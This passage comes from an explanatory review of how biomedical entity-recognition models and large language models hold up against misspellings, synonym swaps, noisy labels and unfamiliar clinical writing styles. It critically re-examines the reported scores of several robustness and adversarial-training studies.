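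Misspellings made by swapping letters are more likely to recur than keyboard errors because each word has fewer of them. If the program leaves the first and last letters in place, as its examples suggest, "acid" has only one possible swap, "aicd", and a seven-letter word such as "disease" has four. With about five neighbours for each key, "disease" has around 35 possible keyboard errors. The training set for swap noise therefore contains many of the exact misspellings in the test set, which may help explain why BioBERT recovers slightly more from swap noise than from keyboard noise. Some of the gain comes from memorizing particular misspellings, and some from a more general tolerance of errors. Scoring the model on misspellings that don't occur in the altered training set would separate the two.

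Word2vec also distorts the study's averages. Araujo and colleagues report that keyboard noise still lowers scores by an average of 21.2% after training on altered text, but the average drop for the four BERT and ELMo models is about 9%.

BioELMo outperforms BioBERT on altered text before the models are trained on such text. After that training, BioBERT scores higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and ties in the other. Reading words as characters therefore seems to help most when a model has not seen misspellings in training. BioBERT may also gain more because fine-tuning can change all of its weights, whereas the ELMo models may have learned about misspellings mainly in their separate labelling network.

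### Can a model do better than before?

Araujo and colleagues write that synonym training can improve on the original performance by up to 5.5%. They suggest that the altered sentences act as extra training data and as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training set too closely.

The 5.5% seems to come from comparing two scores of the same retrained model. After synonym training, the word2vec model based on chemical patents scores .779 on BC5CDR disease synonyms and .738 on the clean sentences, a difference of 5.6%. Its clean score was .772 before that training, so the gain over the original score is only 0.9%, and most of the apparent improvement comes from the drop on clean text. The group's average remaining loss after synonym training, 0.8%, also matches this calculation. Measured against the original clean scores, the loss is 1.8%.

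In six of the 24 synonym comparisons, the score on altered text is higher than the original clean score. BioBERT scores .923 on altered BC4CHEMD text, compared with an original clean score of .919, but the difference is no larger than the standard deviation of the clean score over ten training runs. BlueBERT gains the most, 3.1 points on NCBI-Disease, where its low starting score makes improvement easier.

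None of these six results shows that the models improved on ordinary abstracts. On clean text, synonym training lowered the score in 19 of the 24 comparisons and raised it in two. If the altered sentences had helped mainly by adding training data, clean scores should have risen more often.

### Are the test synonyms really new?

The same lookup altered both the training and test sets, so the model may have memorised many of the substitutes during training. A high score on synonyms after training would be more impressive if the test set contained names that the model had never seen.

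Kim and Kang found that 63.4% of disease mentions in the BC5CDR test set have names that also occur in training. If the lookup always gives a name the same substitute, these mentions would still match after the program had altered both sets. Another 20.8% use a new name for a known disease, and these would match too wherever the lookup gives both names the same substitute. Between 63% and 84% of the mentions in the altered test set would then have a name that the model had seen in training. That is at least as high as the share in the clean test set, so recovery should be nearly complete.

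Two results fit this explanation. First, after synonym training, BlueBERT finds 84.1% of the disease names in the altered test set but only 82.4% of those in the clean one. If the substitutes had been new to the model, they should have been harder to find than the original mix of familiar and unfamiliar names, as new synonyms were in Kim and Kang's test. Second, word2vec's score on BC5CDR disease synonyms rises from .351 to .787, matching its clean score, even though the model recovers poorly whenever the test words are unfamiliar.

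The overlap in names between the altered training and test files is only inferred from the method. Counting the shared names would show whether it exists, and Kim and Kang's three groups could then be scored separately. A stricter test could use some synonyms only in the test set.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used that stricter design for a related task in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*. They trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, to give the identifier for a medical term from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of 17,066 signs and symptoms. They trained one model on the standard names only and another on the standard names and half of the synonyms, and kept the other synonyms for testing. For comparison, they also tested a search program that finds entries sharing at least one word with the query.

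| Test terms | Trained on names only | Trained on names and half the synonyms | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO synonyms kept out of training | 11.2% | 92.7% | – |
| Synonyms from SNOMED CT, another medical vocabulary | 3.7% | 24.8% | 39.6% |
| Everyday terms written by ChatGPT | 4.6% | 23.1% | 26.5% |

Training on some synonyms clearly helped with others from the same vocabulary. HPO synonyms are often close variants, such as "small hippocampus" and "undeveloped hippocampus", so the held-out ones probably shared many words with those in training. Most of the advantage disappeared with terms from other sources, where the simple word search did better. Wang and colleagues' task is harder than entity recognition because the model has to produce the right identifier, not just mark a name. Even so, their results show that a score can depend heavily on whether the training and test synonyms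 come from the same vocabulary.

### From one kind of error to another

Real text mixes inserted, missing and swapped letters, split words and abbreviations, so a useful defence would have to work on errors that the training program didn't produce. Araujo and colleagues don't report how a model trained on keyboard noise performs on swap noise, or the reverse. They also altered the training and test sets at nearly the same rate, so they have no result for lighter noise.

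Some evidence on transfer comes from tasks other than entity recognition. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested BioBERT, SciBERT and two other biomedical encoders on five tasks:

- classifying the relation between a disease and a treatment
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- scoring how similar two sentences are
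- sorting the sentences of an abstract by their role, such as method or result
- answering research questions.

The study used four attack methods that search for damaging changes. Some use the model's gradients, which show how its error responds to each part of the input, while others use only its output scores. Character changes lowered performance by 21 points on average, and replacing words with near-synonyms lowered it by 18.9. The researchers then retrained the models on a mix of original and attacked samples and tested all of them on both kinds of attack. The table averages the results over the four models and five tasks. These averages combine accuracy, F1 and correlation, so they are only a rough summary.

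| Attacked samples in training | Gain on attacked text | Gain on clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 11.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Word changes | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Both | 13.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Average of the three | 11.3 points | 2.4 points |

Training on one kind of change must have helped with the other in at least some cases. On relation classification, BioBERT averaged 69.7 on character attacks and 71.8 on word attacks before retraining. After training on character changes alone, it averaged 84.1 over both. Without any improvement on word attacks, it would have needed 96.4 on character attacks to reach that average, but it scored only 92.2 on clean text. The same reasoning shows that training on word changes helped with character attacks on this task.

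The size of the gains is less certain. Moradi and Samwald don't say whether they generated new adversarial samples against the retrained models or reused the ones that had fooled the original models. If they reused them, some of the gain could come simply from the retrained models having different weaknesses. Some samples also change the meaning of the text. One replaces "acute" with "severe" in a sentence about a heart attack, though a condition can be either without being the other.

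Moradi and Samwald's gains on clean text contrast with the mostly small losses after synonym training in entity recognition. A sentence usually keeps its overall label when one word changes, so altered sentences may be safer training data for classification than for marking exact names. But they did not compare their models with ones trained for equally long on clean text, so extra training could account for part of the 2.4-point gain.

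Wang and colleagues tested whether training on small errors helps with larger ones. They started with the model trained on names and half the synonyms, then trained it for 30 more epochs on sentences with randomly generated one-character errors.

| Errors in the term | Before typo training | After typo training | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong character | 36.2% | 61.8% | 45% |
| Up to three wrong characters | 8.2% | 25.3% | 18.9% |

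Accuracy on terms with up to three wrong characters tripled, although the model had trained only on single errors. The model still got about three quarters of these terms wrong, but Wang and colleagues note that people often found them hard to identify too. They don't report a control trained for 30 more epochs on correctly spelled terms, but it would probably have gained little, because the model already identified its training terms almost perfectly and its training loss had stopped falling.

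Training on artificial errors may prepare models less well for real errors than for artificial ones. Lu and colleagues trained two detectors of misspelled drug names on five kinds of artificial error: inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped letters, and neighbouring-key typos. Both detectors scored much lower on the nursing-home records than on artificial errors, but the drug names in those records were also new to them, so the results don't show how much of the drop was due to the errors themselves.

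### Hiding the names during training

A model can also become more robust without seeing any of the test set's substitutes during training. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) worked on a classifier that labels articles by type, such as randomized trial or case report. The classifier should recognise a trial from words such as "randomized", but it also relied on the drugs and diseases that trials tend to study.

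To test this, the researchers used UMLS to replace the medical terms in each article with different concepts of the same type, such as a late-stage bladder tumour for "colorectal cancer". They also deleted, inserted and moved words at random. These changes would make a medical record inaccurate, but they don't change the type of study, so the labels should still be correct.

They then tried two training methods. The first replaces the medical terms in half of the training articles with a marker for their type, such as "disorder". The second adds another classifier that predicts an article's subject from the model's internal vectors, and trains the model to make that prediction harder. The table gives micro-F1, which pools all the predictions before calculating the score.

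| Training | Clean text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .668 | .573 |
| Hidden terms | .668 | .601 |
| Subject classifier | .671 | .576 |
| Both | .671 | .604 |

Hiding the terms accounts for nearly all of the improvement on altered text. Together, the two methods recover about a third of the original loss and slightly raise scores on clean text. The recovery is smaller than in the stress tests, but overlapping substitutes can't explain it, because the training articles contain markers instead of replacement terms.

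The method doesn't transfer directly to entity recognition, because an entity recogniser has to find the disease name that a publication-type classifier can ignore. A marker for "disorder" would also reveal the answer. With a neutral marker, the model could learn to use the surrounding words, but it would have to learn the form of disease names from other sentences. Kim and Kang's debiasing method, which weakens the influence of each word's usual label, has a similar aim and lowered F1 on clean text.

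### Altering vectors instead of text

Newer work on entity recognition also uses the term "adversarial training" for a method that leaves the text unchanged. The 2025 survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* calls this the white-box type, because the training objective includes a change calculated from the model's loss. The survey's example is RoSeq, an entity recognition system from 2020.

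Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, applied the method to PubMedBERT. In its simplest form, the training program calculates how the model's error would respond to small changes in the word vectors, then moves them in the direction that increases the error fastest:

shifted vector = x + ε × g / ‖g‖

Here x is the original vector, g is the gradient of the loss and ‖g‖ is its length. The constant ε sets the size of the shift. If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with ε = 0.1 the vector moves by (0.06, 0.08). The model trains on the original and shifted vectors together, with the same labels for both.

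Calculating the shifts slows training, so Chen and colleagues also tried using them in only a random half of the batches. They estimate that this cuts the time adversarial training takes by 25% to 50%. The table gives F1 on clean test sets, averaged over four ways of calculating the shift.

| Training | BC5CDR chemicals | BC5CDR diseases | NCBI-Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .933 | .856 | .878 |
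| Shifts in every batch | .936 | .858 | .888 |
| Shifts in half the batches | .936 | .859 | .889 |

Scores rise by at most 0.3 points on BC5CDR. They rise by 1.1 points on NCBI-Disease, but its test set is so small that this is only about ten mentions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method makes models more robust, yet they report no scores on altered text. A small shift keeps a word's vector close to the original, while a misspelling can replace several word pieces with unrelated ones. Better scores on clean abstracts therefore provide little evidence that the model would recognise misspellings such as "paravetamol".

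## Do large language models have the same weakness?

Large language models seem to cope better than BERT-type encoders with an unfamiliar writing style, and typing errors in a question barely change the answers of the stronger ones. Those errors were in the questions, not in the text the models had to search, so this doesn't show that the models can find a misspelled disease or chemical name. But when Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested misspelled names, light keyboard noise lowered the entity recognition scores of BLOOM and Falcon, two models from 2022 and 2023, by a larger percentage than it lowered the score of the encoder mBERT.

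### Clean scores and wrong labels

*Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER* (Ye and Mitchell, 2026) compares four encoders with five language models released between May 2024 and March 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). The comparison uses NCBI-Disease, BC5CDR, MedMentions (21 entity types), MT-Samples (synthetic discharge summaries) and VAERS (safety reports about adverse events).

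The researchers put one to ten annotated examples in each prompt, choosing the training texts most similar to the test text. The model had to copy the test text and insert markers around each name. They also fine-tuned Mistral, the strongest of the open models. The table shows F1 on clean text.

| Collection | Best encoder | GPT-4o, ten examples | Mistral, ten examples | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
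| NCBI-Disease | .891 | .745 | .724 | .869 |
| BC5CDR | .940 | .764 | .770 | .868 |
| MedMentions | .639 | .457 | .509 | .583 |
| MT-Samples | .800 | .614 | .680 | .812 |
| VAERS | .697 | .599 | .546 | .688 |

Given only examples, without fine-tuning, the better of the two language models scores 10 to 17 points below the best encoder. Fine-tuning closes most of the gap, and Mistral slightly outperforms the encoders on MT-Samples.

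The encoder scores on BC5CDR are unusually high. PubMedBERT gets .932 on chemicals and diseases together, while Kim and Kang's separate scores for the same model would average about .90. The two groups may have trained or scored the models differently, so scores are best compared only within the same study.

"Noisy" text in the paper's title means text with wrong labels, not misspelled words. Ye and Mitchell created it by having language models annotate the MedMentions training abstracts, which produced many mistakes. They then removed wrong labels at random to make versions with less noise. They trained the encoder BioLinkBERT on each version, and gave Mistral and GPT-4o ten of the wrongly labelled abstracts as examples in the prompt. The table shows F1 with 10%, 50% and, where available, 60% noise.

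| Source of the labels | BioLinkBERT | Mistral | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | .591 → .455 → .412 | .491 → .433 → .420 | .450 → .417 → .408 |
| Gemma 3 | .594 → .463 → .418 | .483 → .483 → .471 | .455 → .455 → .459 |
| GPT-4o | .595 → .494 | .481 → .471 | .456 → .437 |
| Mistral | .598 → .521 | .497 → .487 | .475 → .485 |

BioLinkBERT loses 8 to 14 points between 10% and 50% noise, while the language models lose at most 6. The ranking changes only when at least half the labels are wrong. At 50% and 60% noise, Mistral overtakes BioLinkBERT in three of six comparisons, and GPT-4o does so in one. Most of these reversals occur with Gemma 3's labels, which leave out many names. The researchers ran the language models only once, on 40 test abstracts, so the smaller leads are uncertain.

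A low score also cannot fall as far. Even with 30% noise, BioLinkBERT scores at least .519, higher than Mistral's .509 with ten correct examples.

The two kinds of model were also exposed to very different amounts of noise. Wrong labels throughout a training set of 2,635 abstracts changed BioLinkBERT's weights, whereas each language model was given ten bad examples and could still rely on what it had learned before. The experiment is good evidence that prompted models tolerate badly labelled examples, but it doesn't test whether they can handle altered text.

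Another of their experiments bears indirectly on synonyms. Mistral outscored the best encoder, .433 to .370, with 20 annotated MedMentions abstracts, but the encoder led .502 to .454 with 100. A prompted model depends less on the names in the task's training set, so its score may drop less than BioBERT's did when a disease appears under a name missing from that set. Testing this would require scoring Mistral separately on seen and new names, as Kim and Kang did for the encoders.

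Language models may also have seen the public benchmarks during pretraining, which could raise their scores on the original text more than on altered text. Ye and Mitchell think this is unlikely for Mistral on MedMentions. When they used test abstracts as prompt examples for a fine-tuned model, its F1 rose from .58 to .67, and they argue that the score would have started higher if the model had already seen the test data. This is weak evidence, since a model can see a text in pretraining without remembering its labels.

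### Notes written by other doctors

A change of writing style is closer to the stress tests, because it alters the text the model reads. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) compared Japanese versions of BERT and Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. They fine-tuned both to recognise disease names in published case reports, then tested them on progress notes.

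Ten physicians produced the 100 notes by each rewriting the same ten exam-style cases in the style they used at work, so the notes aren't real hospital records. The researchers also trained the models on the notes and tested them on the case reports. The table shows exact-match F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Training text | Test text | BERT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Case reports | 73.7 | 78.4 |
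| Case reports | Progress notes | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| Progress notes | Progress notes | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Progress notes | Case reports | 55.5 | 67.2 |

Llama was more robust than BERT to a change of source in both directions. Moving from case reports to notes lowered BERT's score by 13.9 points, a relative drop of 19%, and Llama's by 8.6 points, or 11%. In the other direction, the relative drops were 30% for BERT and 18% for Llama.

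The larger losses when models train on notes and are tested on case reports may come partly from the test design. If the researchers divided the notes at random, the training and test notes would cover the same ten cases and therefore share many disease names. That would raise the scores on notes and make the drop on case reports look larger.

Some of the loss in the first direction may also be because the notes are harder to label. GPT-4o, which had no examples from either source, scored 50.8 on the full set of case reports and 47.7 on the notes. Llama without fine-tuning scored 27.1 and 20.4. Human annotators also found the notes difficult, agreeing exactly on only 61 of 87 names in a sample.

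Shimizu and colleagues also compared the scores by physician and by case. BERT scored very low on some physicians' notes, while Llama's scores varied little between physicians but more between cases. Because each case has its own set of disease names, this suggests that unfamiliar names may lower Llama's scores more than unfamiliar style does. However, the cases also differ in other ways, so this comparison is not a test of synonyms.

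The notes contained no deliberately added typing errors, so the study measures the effect of changing the text's source rather than its spelling. Its result can't be used to estimate the loss from keyboard or swap noise.

A second Japanese study supports the ranking on clean text. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) compared two BERT models with nine open-weight language models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, on a task with 113 entity categories. Without fine-tuning, the best language model scored .337, even though partial matches could count as correct, while the BERT models scored .836 and .841. After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models, scoring .882 to .914.

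These results differ from Ye and Mitchell's, in which encoders usually stayed ahead after fine-tuning. The English encoders were trained on large amounts of biomedical literature, while one of the Japanese encoders was trained on Wikipedia and the other on clinical records. The tasks and scoring rules also differ. Any comparison of robustness should therefore include a strong encoder for the language and type of text. Otherwise, a language model may appear robust only because it is compared with a weak encoder.

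### Typing errors in other tasks

Question answering provides more direct evidence on misspellings, though the task is different. In *BioPulse-QA*, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) asked four models about drug labels, clinical trials and treatment guidelines published between January 2024 and February 2025. A typical question asks for the recommended starting dose of a drug. They added minor spelling and punctuation errors to some of the questions. The table shows F1 before and after the errors were added. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

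| Model | Drug labels | Clinical trials | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .85 → .85 | .45 → .46 | .77 → .77 |
| o1 | .91 → .91 | .42 → .42 | .85 → .85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .89 → .89 | .43 → .42 | .65 → .65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .86 → .86 | .57 → .51 | .84 → .79 |

Typing errors changed the scores of the first three models by at most one point. Llama, the only open model in the test, lost 6 points on trials and 5 on guidelines, so models that a hospital could run on its own computers may be less robust than the other three.

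Only the questions contained errors. The model still had the correctly spelled document and often had to copy its answer from there, so a misspelled word in the question did little damage if the rest of the question made the meaning clear. In entity recognition, however, the misspelled word may be the one the model has to find.

Bhattarai and colleagues also reworded the questions. This changed F1 by between −14% and +23%, and they conclude that the models are more sensitive to rewording than to spelling. But scores rose in seven of the twelve comparisons and fell in four, so the reworded questions were not generally harder. The test also changed whole questions, so it did not isolate the effect of giving a drug or disease another name.

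Joshi and colleagues put errors into the text itself for three other tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease group, and answering questions about medical notes. They used error levels of 10%, 30% and 50%. They altered 20% to 50% of the letters in each chosen word, so the misspellings could be much worse than those in the stress tests.

Across the models, tasks and error levels, typing errors improved performance in four of 24 results, lowered it by less than 5% in eleven and lowered it by 5% to 50% in nine. Removing words did more harm, lowering the score by more than half in four of 24 results.

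The study calls all three of its models large language models, but one is the encoder BlueBERT. The others are a GPT model and a Llama model, whose versions the main text doesn't give. The next table compares the three models on the two classification tasks that all of them performed. It combines typing errors, removed words and homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel").

| Model | Stable or better | Fell by 5% to 50% | Lost more than half |
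|---|---|---|---|
| BlueBERT | 44 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama | 34 | 35 | 3 |

BlueBERT was stable more often than either language model and never lost more than half its score. However, BlueBERT was trained on the tasks, while the language models were given five examples in the prompt, so the type of model may not explain the difference. Each model's 72 results include accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from the same predictions, so they aren't independent. Even so, the results contradict any general claim that language models handle damaged text better than encoders.

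One of their examples shows why a stable classification score can hide a problem for entity recognition. A model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the reference label was digestive disease. When the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the reference label. The altered words apparently influenced the classification less, which raised the score here. An entity recogniser that gave less weight to the same words could miss the disease.

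Wang and colleagues tested an older generative model, a fine-tuned Llama 2, on finding identifiers for medical terms. It performed much worse when the term itself contained errors. Finding identifiers also requires knowing which concept the term refers to, so entity recognition may suffer less.

The models in these misspelling tests are mostly from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models may do better, but a small loss for GPT-4o or o1 on question answering doesn't show how well a current model would mark misspelled names.

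### Swapped names and familiar endings

Research on drug names provides indirect evidence about synonyms. Later researchers cite *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that a model can behave differently when a drug's brand name replaces its generic name. Both names refer to the same drug, so swapping them is a cleaner test of synonymy than replacing "arrhythmia" with "heart conduction disorder". However, the results come from an earlier generation of models, and answering a medical question requires more knowledge than marking a drug name.

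The replacement test by Xian and colleagues, which changes a wrong option in a multiple-choice medical question, looks similar but measures something else, because the new option isn't a synonym for the old one. Their program chooses replacements according to how far their vectors are from the vector of the correct answer:

probability of choosing a name = hⁿ / sum of hⁿ over all candidate names

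Here h is the distance, and the researchers choose n. Suppose two candidates have distances of 0.2 and 0.8. With n = 1, the program chooses the distant name 80% of the time, and with n = −1 it chooses the close one 80% of the time. With n = 0, both are equally likely.

Some of these replacements made models from 2024 or earlier change a correct answer to a wrong one. These models' medical knowledge was therefore easy to disturb, but a model could fail this test and still recognise both names as diseases.

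Parts of a name can also affect a model's answer. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer a drug's properties from the ending of its name. Many generic names have a standard ending for their drug class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. The researchers joined real endings to invented beginnings to make names such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models what the drug was or whether it worked for a condition. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which are newer than those in the misspelling tests.

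When an invented drug name had a real ending, the models were more likely to treat the drug as real or choose the definition that matched the ending. In the multiple-choice test, this effect was stronger in larger models. Meditron3-7B, a medically trained model, was among the most likely to accept invented names, so medical training didn't prevent the mistake.

The researchers compared four versions of a real drug's name to measure how much a model depends on the name's ending. The probabilities below are invented examples of how likely a model is to choose the correct definition.

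| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | .90 |
| dimicillin | invented | real | .70 |
| ampiglimto | real | invented | .20 |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented | .10 |

The ending's score is the probability gained from a real ending alone, divided by the gain from the complete real name:

ending score = (.70 − .10) / (.90 − .10) = .75

The real beginning alone scores .125 by the same method. The remaining .125 comes from having the correct beginning and ending together.

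Mo and colleagues calculated these scores for 653 drugs with three 7-billion-parameter models. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo 3 relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and on the complete name for 115, while Qwen2.5 relied mainly on the ending for 206 and on the complete name for 157. Most of the remaining drugs gave no reliable signal. OLMo relied more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text.

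Relying on word endings could help with entity recognition. A model that has never seen "dimicillin" could still correctly mark it as a chemical, because the task doesn't require knowing whether the drug exists. This reliance may also explain why models recognize some synonyms more easily than others. The generic name troglitazone has the standard ending of its drug class, "-glitazone", but the brand name Rezulin doesn't. A model that relies on endings and has rarely seen either name should recognize troglitazone more easily.

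By the same reasoning, the position of a typing error should matter. An error near the beginning of "ampicillin" leaves the clue "-cillin" intact, while an error in the ending removes it. Mo and colleagues replaced whole parts of names rather than single letters, so this prediction still needs a test.

### What differs from an encoder, and what doesn't

Large language models probably benefit from the size and variety of their pretraining text. Ye and Mitchell report that Llama 3.1 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from general web pages. BioBERT's additional biomedical training used about 18 billion tokens from abstracts and articles, which are usually edited. Web text contains far more misspellings, informal names and shorthand, so a large language model has probably seen many variants that BioBERT hasn't.

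This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that further pretraining on misspelled words makes BERT more robust. Shimizu and colleagues expected varied pretraining to help with unfamiliar styles. But their two models also differed in size, architecture and output format, so the comparison can't show which difference made Llama more robust.

Most language models still split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a wrong letter can break up a drug name much as it does in BERT. The damage may matter less to a model that has learned to combine unusual pieces. Qwen2.5 7B lost only a few points when researchers split correctly spelled Chinese questions into single characters. Mo and colleagues also found no significant link between how a drug name was split and how much a model relied on the name's ending. Neither result measures the effect of a misspelling.

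A language model usually writes out the names it finds and may correct their spelling, whereas an encoder only labels the tokens it receives. If a text contains "morphnie" and the model returns "morphine", it has identified the drug but returned a string that isn't in the text. Under the matching rules of Han and colleagues, this would count as both a missed name and a false alarm. Even their relaxed rule requires one string to contain the other. A robustness test that compares strings could therefore penalise a model for correctly recognising a misspelled name.

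Asking the model to copy the text exactly may not solve this. When Ye and Mitchell added rules telling Llama 3.1 8B to preserve the text, including typing errors, and to insert only the markers, valid outputs fell from 33 to 23 out of 40 abstracts. With the usual prompt and ten examples, the model gave invalid outputs for 29.3% of the NCBI-Disease abstracts, and the researchers excluded these when calculating F1. If misspellings made invalid outputs more common, a score that excluded them would understate the loss in performance.

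Limits on output length can also cut off names at the end of long outputs. Han and colleagues raised the limit from 900 tokens to between 2,600 and 4,096, which increased relaxed F1 by 5.2 to 8.5 points. Altered text may reach a fixed limit sooner, because misspelled words often split into more tokens and substituted names can contain more words. A fair comparison with an encoder would set the limit high enough for the altered sentences and count invalid outputs as failures.
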